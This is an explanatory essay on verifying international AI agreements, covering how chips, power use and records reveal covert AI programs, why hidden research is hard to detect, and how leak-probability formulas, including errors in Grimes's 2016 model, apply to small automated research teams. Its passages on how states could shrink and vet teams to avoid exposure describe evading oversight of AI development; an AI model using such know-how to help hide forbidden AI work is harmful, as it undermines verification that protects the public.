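# Program size, leak probability and secrecy in small automated AI research teams

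## Why the number of people who know a secret matters to arms agreements

In an arms agreement, states promise one another to limit a weapon or a dangerous technology. The promise is worth little unless each state can verify that the others are keeping it. Verifiers count missiles and photograph factories, but they also rely on people who know about a violation to reveal it. A large secret program needs many staff, and the more people know a secret, the more likely it seems that one of them will give it away. This now matters to proposals for limiting artificial intelligence because AI systems are doing more of the work of AI research, so a state that wanted to cheat might manage it with a few dozen trusted people.

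The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training AI models above a set size and bans research that brings superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) closer. In July 2026 another nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A blog post about that proposal, Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, describes it as essentially an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together so that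 neither has to worry about the other racing ahead.

Suppose two states sign an agreement restricting AI development, and one of them cheats by setting up a covert program. A covert program is AI development that a state or company hides because an agreement or law forbids it. The verifier, which may be the other state or an international body, has to find the program with whatever evidence it can get.

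### Chips, buildings, power and paper

AI developers need three inputs. Data are the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods, written as code, that turn the data into a working model. Compute is the hardware that does the calculations and, loosely, the amount of calculation it does. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge compute the easiest of the three to control. Chips are physical objects, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones. Code and data are harder to control because anyone who holds them can copy them and has no good way to prove that no copy exists.

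The usual unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Analysts can spot such a site's substations and transmission lines on satellite images, but smaller sites are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues rated how much various methods would help one state check on another's chips, for clusters (groups of chips that work together) of different sizes. They also calculated how long each cluster would take to reach 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the limit above which their draft agreement bans training runs.

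| H100-equivalents in the cluster | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to reach the banned scale | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | 731 |
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | very useful | somewhat | no | no |
| Power monitoring | very useful | very useful | no | no | no |
| Supply-chain records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
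| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |
| Whistleblower programs | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the general pattern is hard to argue with. Images and electricity stop helping somewhere around a thousand chips. A hundred chips draw about 70 kilowatts, and they would cross the line in four months. (Crossing the line is not the same as winning a race. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the banned amount of training, so a covert program that hoped to overtake today's best systems would need far more than a hundred chips.)

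Paper records help at every size, within limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly because giant data centres are hard to hide and partly because firms such as Nvidia and TSMC keep customer records. But sales records only identify buyers the sellers know about. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The median is enough for six of the largest clusters in the table, and China would be one of the treaty's two leading parties.

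A party that cheats on an agreement can also hide the building, but this often means letting more people know the secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of an underwater data centre. Satellites would not find it, but only a few companies know how to build one, and their staff would then know about the job. Forged accounts raise the same problem, because the people who forge them would know too.

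### Why research leaves so little behind

A verifier who has found a data centre still does not know what it is being used for. AI chips are general-purpose, and Harack and colleagues conclude that most details of AI development are invisible from outside by default. If two sites have the same chips and power use, one might be running a customer-service chatbot and the other a forbidden training run.

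Research is harder to detect than training. Researchers produce ideas about how to train or run a model better. RAND, an American policy research organisation, notes that such insights exist as code, documentation, communications and human knowledge, and that a conversation can be enough to share one. Testing these ideas requires chips, which leaves some trace, but the amounts can be modest and the experiments can run among legitimate jobs. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. They are less hopeful about detecting small efforts, which "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware".

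Hidden research also makes the physical checks less effective. Better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability by about a factor of three each year. If a covert team kept up that pace for four years, about 120 chips would do the work that 10,000 did at the start, and satellites would go from very useful to useless, as the table shows. Scher and colleagues give this as their main reason for restricting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

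The verifier wants to know that no forbidden research is going on. A state can give a believable account of what a known team is doing, but Harack and colleagues point out that it can hardly show that no other team exists, because any amount of openness about the first team is compatible with a second one elsewhere. To find out about a second team, the verifier needs someone who knows about it.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for AI, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence services, which includes intercepting signals and breaking into computers as well as recruiting sources. These three rely on the difficulty large groups have in colluding without a leak. They are cheap, and states could set them up at short notice, whereas the technical layers still need years of engineering.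 They also help protect the technical layers. For example, a state that wanted to put a secret weakness into a chip design would have to get the change through several levels of approval at the manufacturer, and anyone who approved it could reveal it.

### Leaks, penetrations and exposures

People use the word "leak" loosely, and arguments about secrecy go wrong when it covers too much. In a hypothetical case, a government has put 400 smuggled chips in the basement of a provincial hospital, and thirty people know what they are for. One of them, an engineer, tells her brother at a wedding that she trains models the treaty forbids, but he thinks she is boasting and forgets about it.

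That is a leak because the secret has reached someone who should not have it, whether or not he understood or believed it. This leak has no consequences, and the program continues.

Suppose the brother does remember the story and repeats it to a friend who reports to the rival state's intelligence service. A leak that reaches a foreign service is a penetration. Even so, the service has only a second-hand remark from a wedding, with no address or document. It probably has similar remarks on file, some about programs that do not exist.

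Exposure is a leak or other discovery that gives the verifying side enough evidence to conclude that a covert program exists. In the hospital case, a second engineer might hand over the delivery notes and the address, or an inspector might notice, without any leak, that a provincial hospital uses too much electricity. Either way, the evidence has to be strong, because under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. If either state were the suspect, an inspection would need its own consent, which weak evidence such as the wedding story will not secure.

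It also matters who the program is secret from. A rival intelligence service that learns of a covert program may well keep quiet, because revealing what it knows can reveal how it found out. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. If the rival state is itself the verifier and its evidence is good, the program is already exposed, even if the public never learns of it. If the verifier is an international body, it cannot use that evidence until the service shares it. A program can therefore stay secret from the public for years after the verifier has discovered it, so a lack of news coverage is weak evidence that the secret held.

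The number that matters is the number of witting people, those who know enough to reveal that the covert program exists and breaks the rules. The payroll includes unwitting people, such as the electrician who wired the hospital basement, and omits some witting ones, such as the minister who approved the plan. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers and administrators. Most had no idea that they were helping to build a bomb.

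N is the number of people who know the secret at a given time. The simplest models of secrecy multiply N, rather than the number of people on the payroll, by each person's chance of giving the secret away. States try to keep N low through compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that each person knows only the part needed for the job. Compartmentalisation has limits because people who don't know the secret still hold pieces of evidence. For example, an electrician who has never heard of the program can still describe its wiring if an investigator thinks to ask.

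### How many people the work takes today

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors that companies had listed for recent models and got 2,708: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and between 168 and 199 for each of three Chinese models. The estimate is rough because they then nearly doubled that total to account for Anthropic, xAI and some others, which do not publish enough detail to count.

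They think a much smaller group within the 5,000, probably numbering in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. The support for this is thinner, consisting of a common belief in the field and a 2025 remark by David Luan, who headed Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence, that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. Luan's figure is one executive's guess about whom he would trust, not a count of the people involved. Baker and colleagues counted the names listed for individual models and found 85 "core contributors" out of 287 for GPT-4, 222 out of 529 for Llama 3, and 712 out of 1,254 for Gemini. Companies define "core" differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who could report a violation, such as those who build and maintain the data centres. Still, "hundreds" looks about right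 for a single frontier model built the way companies have built them so far.

The wider circles are much larger. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and perhaps tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues find the small size of the inner circle reassuring, because if only a few thousand people can do the work, other states can interview them, track their employment, and offer asylum to any who come forward.

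That reassurance depends on the work needing those people. In automated AI research, AI systems propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, while humans set the direction or only monitor the work. Baker and colleagues warn that such automation could shrink the human staff and weaken every check that depends on people, although they expect some humans to remain as leaders, overseers and data centre operators. A state with such systems might not need anyone from the list of 5,000.

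Automation also bears on a disagreement about how useful insiders are to a verifier. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for checking on another state, and they expect even a carefully compartmentalised state project to involve many personnel. Harack and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They argue that a cheating state can keep the people who know away from interviewers, employ only loyal people, and threaten the families of any others. They therefore assume that whistleblowing works in open settings such as academic research but fails for militaries and secret government projects. Both views can be right, depending on the size of the project, because a state that needs two thousand people who know the secret will struggle to find enough it can vouch for, while a state that needs only forty can take the time to choose them carefully.

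Today, hundreds or thousands of people would have to know about a covert frontier AI program. If AI systems replaced most of them and only a few dozen people had to know, a verifier would lose potential sources, because fewer people could reveal the secret. The size of the overall loss depends on whether each of the few dozen is as likely to talk as each member of the larger group was, and on whether the AI systems create new ways for the secret to get out.

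## The standard formula for leaks over time

Estimating that loss requires a formula that converts a number of people into a probability of exposure. The usual formula comes from the mathematics of rare events, which engineers apply to breakdowns and physicists to radioactive decay. The derivation takes only a few lines and is worth following because the best-known published version contains two mistakes, only one of which its author has corrected.

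### From one person to a group

The standard formula assumes that a witting person, such as an engineer who knows what the chips in the hospital basement are for, has the same small chance of exposing the secret every day, on purpose or by accident, however long she has already kept it. Her per-person leak rate, p, is this chance expressed per year. Her chance of getting through one day without exposing the secret is then 1 − p/365, and her chance of getting through a year is that number raised to the power 365. Dividing the year into hours or seconds brings the result ever closer to exp(−p), where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Over T years, her chance of keeping the secret is exp(−pT).

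If N people know the secret and each keeps it independently of the others, their chances multiply, and the chance that all of them keep it for T years is exp(−NpT). Suppose also that one leak from any of them is enough. Then:

chance of exposure by time T = 1 − exp(−NpT)

The product Np is the hazard, the yearly rate of exposure given that the secret has not yet been exposed. Suppose 1,000 people know a secret and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of exposing it. The hazard is then 0.1 a year, and the chance of exposure is 9.5% after one year, 50% after about 6.9 years, 63% after ten and 95% after thirty.

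N, p and T appear only as a product, so 1,000 people keeping a secret for ten years run the same risk as 100 people keeping it for a century. The hazard, Np, is constant, so a secret that has survived twenty years is as likely to come out in the next year as it was in the first. The time a group takes to reach a given risk is a constant divided by the hazard. That constant is 0.051 for a 5% risk, 0.69 for 50% and 3.0 for 95%.

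When the size of the group changes, total person-years replace N × T in the formula. This total is the integral of N over time. If ten people know the secret for five years and then only four of them know it for another five, the total is 50 + 20 = 70 person-years, and the chance of exposure is 1 − exp(−70p). If people have different leak rates, the hazard is the sum of their rates.

Independence is harder to defend, since colleagues influence one another. The assumption that one leak is enough is also harder to defend. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points to Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, who alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the US National Security Agency (NSA) access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress got involved, but little came of it until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. To meet this objection,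 p should count only exposures like Snowden's, not leaks like Klein's.

If the verifier needs two people to tell the same story, shrinking the team reduces the chance of exposure by more than the standard formula implies. The chance of at least two leaks is 1 − exp(−NpT) × (1 + NpT), which at low risk is close to half the square of NpT. For the 1,000 people above, requiring two leaks lowers the chance of exposure in the first year from 9.5% to about 0.5%. Halving the group to 500 then cuts that chance to roughly a quarter, whereas the one-leak formula would only halve it.

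### The best-known version

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a formula of this type to estimate how long so many people could have kept quiet if NASA had faked the moon landings or drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer. The paper got a lot of press. According to Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, a speaker on BBC radio even used it as evidence for the resurrection of Christ, since so many witnesses could hardly have kept up a lie. Hagen thinks the paper fails but still treats it as perhaps the best case anyone has made that conspiracies tend to come out.

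Grimes considered only leaks from inside, deliberate or accidental, and assumed that one of them ends the secret. His formula for the chance of failure, L, is:

L = 1 − exp(−T[1 − (1 − p)^N])

The square bracket stands where the plain formula has Np. He then considered three ways in which N might change over time.

In the first case N stays constant, because the deception needs continual upkeep and the conspirators replace anyone who leaves. A working covert AI program would most resemble this case. In the second case the secret concerns a single past event, so nobody new has to learn it, and those who know it grow old and die. He modeled their deaths with a Gompertz curve, a standard model of human mortality in which the risk of death rises exponentially with age (with his numbers, it doubles about every eight years). In the third case something removes people quickly, so N halves at regular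 intervals.

He thought the third case unrealistic, because killing off conspirators would be another conspiracy and would frighten the survivors into talking. To allow for this, he tried letting p grow at the same rate as N shrinks. The product Np then stays constant, so by the plain formula removing people would not make a leak less likely.

For p he used 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about one leaker a year among 245,000 people. He chose this value, the lowest of three he inferred from exposed scandals, to favour the conspirators. Critics dispute that anyone can infer p from those scandals.

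With this p and a constant group, he calculated how many people could share a secret while keeping the chance of exposure at or below 5%. For five years the limit is 2,521 people according to his text and formula; his table gives 2,531, which is probably an error. The limit is 1,257 people for ten years, 251 for fifty years and 125 for a hundred years. Each limit multiplied by its number of years comes to roughly 12,500 to 12,600 person-years.

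He calculated how long large conspiracies would take to become 95% likely to be exposed, counting everyone employed by the relevant organisations as a conspirator. The result was 3.68 years for a faked moon landing, with 411,000 people, and 3.17 years for a suppressed cancer cure, with 714,000.

### A risk that fell with time

Grimes's first mistake was to put the changing N of a shrinking group into the formula for a constant hazard. In one of his graphs, the group starts with 5,000 people and halves every ten years, with a p of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The chance that the secret has come out rises to 12% after 14 years and then declines. When the group shrinks through ageing instead of rapid removal, the chance reaches 38% after 29 years before declining.

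The cumulative chance of a leak cannot fall over time, because a secret that has come out stays out. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) compared the graph to a medical trial in which dead patients come back to life if the doctors wait long enough. Robbins, who checked the graph with a small computer simulation, explains that the formula calculates the risk at each date as if the group had always been at its current, reduced size.

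After fifty years of halving, 156 of the 5,000 people are left. The faulty formula counts only those 156 people over the whole fifty years, which gives about 7,800 person-years and a 4% risk. But thousands of people knew the secret in the early decades, so the real total is about 70,000 person-years and the risk is 29%. The risk never goes much above 30%, because the group shrinks towards zero. For the ageing group, the correct curve rises and levels off at about 56%.

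Grimes replied to the comment within hours and accepted the point. In March 2016 the journal published his *Correction* (Grimes 2016), which replaces the constant-hazard formula with an integral, so that every curve now rises or levels off. Richard Tol, an economist, commented under the original paper that the statistician David Cox had published survival models with changing probabilities in 1972 and that they were now textbook material. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, correctly answered that this mistake had only understated the risk of exposure and that the paper's conclusions rested on groups of constant size.

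The original paper put the limit for an ageing group at around 650 people, if the risk of a leak was never to pass 5% while any of them lived. Over the same period, the corrected formula allows only about 380. The correction gives a limit of 1,328, which can look like an increase, but that figure covers only the first ten years.

### A hazard that cannot exceed one a year

The second mistake, which affects groups of constant size too, is that Grimes put a probability in the square bracket, where the formula needs a rate. If p is one person's chance of leaking within a year, then (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody in the group leaks that year, and 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one person does. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) correctly uses a similar expression as a probability, the chance that a coalition of hospital staff keeps its collusion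 secret.

If a telephone exchange receives forty calls an hour on average, the rate is forty, but the chance of at least one call in an hour is just under one. Using that chance as the rate would give about one call an hour, even if the traffic doubled. Likewise, the bracket can never exceed one leak a year, however many people know the secret.

The time to reach a 95% risk is 3.0 divided by the hazard, so by this formula no group can reach it in under 3.0 years. For the 714,000 people in the cancer-cure case, Np is 714,000 × 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or 2.92 leaks a year, and the plain formula gives 3.00 / 2.92, or about 1.03 years. The bracket is only 0.946, which gives 3.00 / 0.946, or 3.17 years, as in the paper. The table compares the two formulas for groups of different sizes, with the same p.

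| People who know | Time to a 95% risk, Grimes's formula | Time to a 95% risk, plain formula |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18,300 years | 18,300 years |
| 1,000 | 734 years | 732 years |
| 22,000 | 34.8 years | 33.3 years |
| 411,000 | 3.68 years | 1.78 years |
| 714,000 | 3.17 years | 1.03 years |
| 8 billion | 3.00 years | 48 minutes |

The last row is absurd, because nobody would be left to tell, but it shows the ceiling clearly. The fault also affects p, because Grimes used the formula to work out p from a known case. The plain formula would have given him a value about 6% lower.

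The correction of March 2016 keeps the bracket, and so does Grimes (2021), *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which calls it the hazard function. The 2021 paper measures time in weeks and sets p at 7.69 × 10⁻⁸ a week, which is almost the same per-person rate as before. The change of unit raised the ceiling from one leak a year to one leak a week. In 2016, 714,000 drug company employees took 3.17 years, or 165 weeks, to reach a 95% risk of a leak. In 2021, 886,640 drug company employees took 45 weeks. The second group was only about a quarter larger, which cannot account for the difference. The plain formula, which gives the same answers in weeks or years, gives about 53 weeks for the first group and 44 for the second.

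Hardly anyone noticed the error. The comment by nmrqip deals only with groups that change in size, and Bauch states in reply that the constant case uses the Poisson model (the standard model of independent random events) correctly. Robbins came close in the same discussion when he described the constant-population model as a standard Poisson distribution "with a probability plugged into it". Plugging in a probability is the error, but he was complaining that the paper had nothing original left. Hagen's long critique focuses on the assumptions and the choice of cases.

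The Dutch sceptics' blog Kloptdatwel caught the error five days after the paper came out. A note added to its post *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016) gives the correct exponent for a constant group, NpT, with which a secret kept by 714,000 people would come out much sooner than Grimes had calculated. A comment below the post points out that under his formula there is a minimum time to exposure, however large N is. The comment puts this minimum at about four months for a 50% risk, but the correct figure is 0.69 years, or about eight months. When the journal's correction appeared, another comment pointed out that the correction was also wrong. Grimes still used the bracket five years later.

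Correcting the mistake does not help the theories he wanted to refute, because a hoax with 400,000 participants would come out even faster than he thought. Using his formula to compare programs of different sizes requires more care, because above a few hundred thousand people it shows almost no benefit from making the group smaller.

### What this means for a team of dozens

The two formulas give nearly the same result for small groups. When Np is small, the bracket is approximately Np − (Np)²/2, so it is lower than the true hazard by a fraction of about Np/2. With 40 people and a p of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, the gap is less than one part in ten thousand. Even with the highest of the three values that Grimes inferred, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, it is only half a percent.

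However, Np has to be small, not just N. If each of the 40 had a 1% chance per year of exposing the program, the true hazard would be 0.40, but the bracket would give 0.33. The time to a 95% risk would then be 7.5 years by the plain formula and 9 years by his. The plain formula is simpler and has no ceiling, so there is no reason to use his.

Grimes suspected that successful conspiracies stay secret mainly because few people know about them, and less because those people are unusually discreet. His formula cannot test that, since it takes p, each person's yearly chance of leaking, as given. For a small team, the risk of exposure depends almost entirely on p. Forty people trying to keep a secret for ten years run a 0.16% risk of exposure if p is 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, and a 98% risk if p is 1%.

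## Estimating how often one person leaks

Nobody can observe p directly, so Grimes worked backwards from three secrets that came out. For each he estimated how many people had known and how long the secret had lasted, and then calculated what p must have been.

### Three scandals and a coin toss

PRISM, a secret NSA program for spying on internet users, had run for about six years when Snowden, a contractor, exposed it in 2013. Grimes put the number of people involved at 30,000, the agency's total staff.

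In the Tuskegee experiment, the US Public Health Service observed Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, and kept withholding penicillin after doctors knew it cured the disease. Grimes counted 25 years, from 1947 until Peter Buxtun's disclosures in 1972. He used a headcount of 6,700, a recent figure for the officers of the entire service.

Grimes's last case was the FBI's forensic laboratory. Frederic Whitehurst, who had written hundreds of letters to his superiors about the lab's unsound methods, went public in 1998. A later official review found that at least 26 of the 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony. Grimes set the number of people at 500, the size of the modern forensic staff, and the duration at six years.

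To get a probability from how long a secret lasted, Grimes assumed that each secret had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the date it came out. For a group of constant size, the hazard is then 0.69 divided by the number of years the secret lasted. For PRISM this is 0.69/6, or about 0.116 a year, and dividing that by 30,000 people gives a p of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Grimes got 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ because of the misplaced probability in his formula. His values for Tuskegee and the FBI are 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.45 × 10⁻⁴.

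He describes these values as lower bounds, but the 50% assumption cannot guarantee that, because how long a secret lasts depends partly on luck. A secret would have about a 2.5% chance of coming out within six years if the hazard were 0.004 a year, and about a 2.5% chance of lasting that long if it were 0.61. By the usual 95% standard, one exposure after six years is compatible with hazards almost 150 times apart.

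### Where the sixtyfold difference comes from

PRISM and the FBI scandal both lasted six years by Grimes's count, so his method gives them the same hazard. The whole sixtyfold difference in p comes from dividing that hazard by 30,000 people for PRISM and by 500 for the FBI, so it isn't evidence that FBI staff are less discreet than NSA staff. The close agreement between PRISM and Tuskegee is also a coincidence, because Tuskegee lasted about four times as long and involved slightly less than a quarter as many people.

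Grimes knew his headcounts were too high. He writes that far fewer than 30,000 people would have known about PRISM, and that Tuskegee mainly concerned a small division for venereal diseases. He kept the high numbers because they lower his estimate of p, which favours the conspirators.

Suppose that only 300 people knew enough about PRISM to expose it. The hazard stays the same, but p rises a hundredfold, to 4.09 × 10⁻⁴. Forty people keeping a secret for ten years would then run a 15% risk of exposure instead of 0.16%. The same thing happens if the FBI secret belonged only to the 28 hair analysts. In that case p is about 0.0044, and the forty people run an 83% risk. (Grimes had a reason for not using 28, which is that Whitehurst exposed problems across the whole forensic department.)

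The estimate of p also depends on the starting date. Grimes counted from 1992, because Whitehurst's letters show that the FBI knew by then that the methods were bad. Counting from 1932, when the FBI laboratory opened, would give 66 years of secrecy and lower p to 2.11 × 10⁻⁵. Grimes reasonably rejected this, because nobody in the early decades is likely to have known about the problem. But Whitehurst, the eventual whistleblower, was already complaining in 1992. The six years therefore measure how long one determined objector took to make the matter public, which is a poor guide to how often such a person turns up among 500 employees.

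In the comment thread that nmrqip started on the journal's website, Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when the estimate from one was over fifty times the others. Bauch, the handling editor, replied that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but the three cases supply only two durations, six years and 25 years. The rest of the variation comes from the headcounts, which Grimes himself considered unreliable.

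### The secrets that are still secret

All three of these secrets came out. Secrets that people are still keeping cannot be in the data, and they probably include many of the best-kept ones. This selection bias can be very large.

If a hundred secret programs each have a hazard of 1% a year, nine or ten will have come out after ten years, on average about five years after they began. A researcher who knows only about those and uses Grimes's method will divide 0.69 by five and get a hazard of 14% a year, which is 14 times too high. If the true hazard is 0.1%, we would expect only about one program to have come out, but its expected lifetime is again about five years. The researcher still gets 14%, which is now 140 times too high. The estimate depends on how long the researcher has been watching and hardly at all on the true hazard.

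The right calculation is the number of exposures divided by the combined years that all hundred programs stayed secret. This requires the researcher to know about the programs that were never exposed.

Grimes concedes that using exposed conspiracies may make his estimate of p too high. He replies that the true p is probably higher than his estimate because his other choices were so conservative, and he points out that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. Watergate doesn't help his case, because it is another exposed conspiracy. His point about conservative choices has some merit, since inflated headcounts do lower the estimate, perhaps a hundredfold. But nobody knows how much selecting exposed conspiracies raises it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

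Setting p too low did not weaken his argument against huge hoaxes, but estimating the chance that forty people will keep a secret requires the actual value.

### Cartels, and how to count what nobody has caught

Economists have the same difficulty when they study cartels, which are groups of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. *The economic impact of cartels and anti-cartel enforcement* points out that the cartels authorities have observed are not a reliable guide to the ones they haven't. Some studies have found ways to reduce this problem.

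*Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimated the chance of indictment using the lifetimes of cartels that the US Department of Justice had prosecuted. It assumed that cartels form and end at random, each at a constant rate, so that lifetimes follow an exponential curve like the one in the standard formula. If most lifetimes are short, the detection rate is high and few cartels are still operating. For 1961 to 1988, the paper put a price-fixing conspiracy's chance of indictment in a given year at no more than 13 to 17%. *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) reports that other researchers got 12.9 to 13.3% when they applied the same method to Europe from 1969 to 2007.

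These estimates are upper bounds because they describe only cartels that the authorities eventually caught. Cartels that are never caught presumably face a lower risk, so the method leaves a selection bias that pushes the estimates upward.

Ormosi borrowed a different method from ecology. If a biologist catches, tags and releases 100 fish in a lake, then catches ten of them again in a second netting, each tagged fish had about a 10% chance of being caught the second time. But in a real lake some of the tagged fish will have died or swum away, so the biologist has to net the lake repeatedly. A fish caught in the first and third nettings must have been in the lake during the second but not been caught. With enough records like this, the biologist can estimate the chance of being caught separately from the chance of still being there.

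Ormosi applied capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate fish populations, to firms caught by the European Commission. His data covered 110 cases and 492 firms, 94 of which the Commission had caught more than once. The estimated annual chance of catching a firm was below 20% in all but three years from 1985 to 2005, and often below 10%. His later dataset covers 588 firms and extends to 2009.

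After a first capture, a firm had a 29% chance of remaining among the catchable firms the following year, compared with 88% in later years. Some of the firms that dropped out had presumably stopped fixing prices, while others may have learned to hide it better. The method cannot distinguish the two groups. It also has no data on firms that the Commission never caught, so Ormosi treats his figures as another upper bound.

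Neither study counts the people who knew about each cartel. If ten people knew about a typical cartel, and every detection came through one of them, a yearly risk of 13 to 17% would mean a p of about 1.4 to 1.9%, several thousand times Grimes's value. Ten is a guess, though, and some of the risk does not come from insiders, because the Commission also finds cartels through surprise raids and complaints from outsiders.

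### What happened to Arthur Andersen's clients

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen to study cases that would normally have stayed hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies until late 2001, when the scandal at its client Enron brought it down. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to go through the old accounts. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also scrutinized these companies.

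The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the companies could not have been reacting to the extra scrutiny. One measure was restatements, in which a company corrects misleading accounts (the study left out clerical errors). The reported totals and ratios imply that 51 of the Andersen clients (14.4%) had to restate, compared with 117 of the others (4.9%). If both groups had misreported equally often, and the scrutiny of the Andersen clients uncovered everything, then normal scrutiny caught only about 34% of cases.

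Dyck and his co-authors combined restatements with frauds that auditors had detected, and estimated that one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% interval of 24 to 45%. Two broader measures, enforcement actions by the financial regulator and shareholder lawsuits, gave 52% and 47%. They trust these estimates less because new auditors would not expect to find every case of, say, undisclosed price fixing.

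Two findings count against the objection that Andersen's clients were simply more dishonest. They were no worse than other companies on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, and the difference in detection disappeared between 2004 and 2006, after the extra attention had faded. The assumption that the scrutiny found every fraud is less believable, but if it missed some, the share that normally comes to light is below one-third. Dyck and colleagues calculate from their estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

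The one-third figure is a share of all frauds, not a yearly rate, so it can't be used as a value of p, but it gives some idea of how much a list of exposed cases leaves out. For every known corporate fraud, at least two more have probably gone unnoticed, even though listed companies publish accounts, pay outside auditors and attract lawyers looking for cases. A secret government program faces much less of this scrutiny, so the share of cases that stay hidden is probably larger.

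### Americans who spied

The secrets betrayed in espionage are closer to the kind that matters here, and somebody has counted the people who could have betrayed them. The Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center keeps a database of Americans known to have spied or tried to. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed the 209 people in it. Most had been convicted, but some had defected or died before a trial.

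Sixty-seven of them began spying between 1990 and 2015. Of these, 37 held a security clearance when they started, or 1.4 a year. The rest mostly relied on an accomplice, on memory or on unclassified material. In October 2014, 4.5 million people held clearances, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). If that number is roughly right for the whole period, about one cleared person in three million began spying each year and was later found out. For the 1.4 million with Top Secret clearance, the rate was about one in 1.4 million a year.

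The lower of these rates is about a thirteenth of Grimes's lowest p. Even if the known spies were only a third of the total, as with corporate fraud, the true rate would still be only about a quarter of that p.

The denominator is uncertain because the government only began counting clearances systematically in 2010, and many of the people it counts never see anything classified. During the 1980s, 50 people with clearances began spying, or five a year. If 4.5 million people held clearances, that would be about 1.1 per million each year, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* notes that the number of cleared people may have been higher at some points in the Cold War.

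The numerator also has a selection problem, which Herbig acknowledges. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student in Washington. She worked for several American government agencies and recruited Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. The FBI learned about Velazquez from Montes in 2002, but the public didn't learn about her until 2013. Before then, anyone calculating the rate for the 1980s from public sources would have left her out.

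Of the 207 people whose route into espionage Herbig could establish, 120 volunteered, usually by approaching an embassy. Friends or relatives recruited 30 of the other 87, and foreign intelligence services recruited the rest.

Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209 people. Divided loyalties, Herbig's term for putting another country or cause before the United States, came next with 52, followed by disgruntlement, usually about a job, with 27. Among those who began after 1990, divided loyalties were almost as common a motive as money. Of the 50 people in this later group whose payment is known, 34 received nothing.

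Herbig has no separate category for people who thought the secret itself was wrong. This is a serious gap when estimating p for a program that breaks a treaty, because most cleared people keep secrets they have no particular reason to consider illegitimate.

Over the whole period, the authorities stopped 54 of the 209 before they passed anything on. Another 38 lasted less than a year, 61 lasted between one and five years, and 56 lasted longer. The share with careers of five years or more fell from 37% among those who began before 1980 to 26% in the 1980s and 18% after 1990. Herbig calls this heartening, but part of the decline could be due to spies who had not yet been caught. A careful spy who began in 2008 and was still at work in 2015 would not be in the database.

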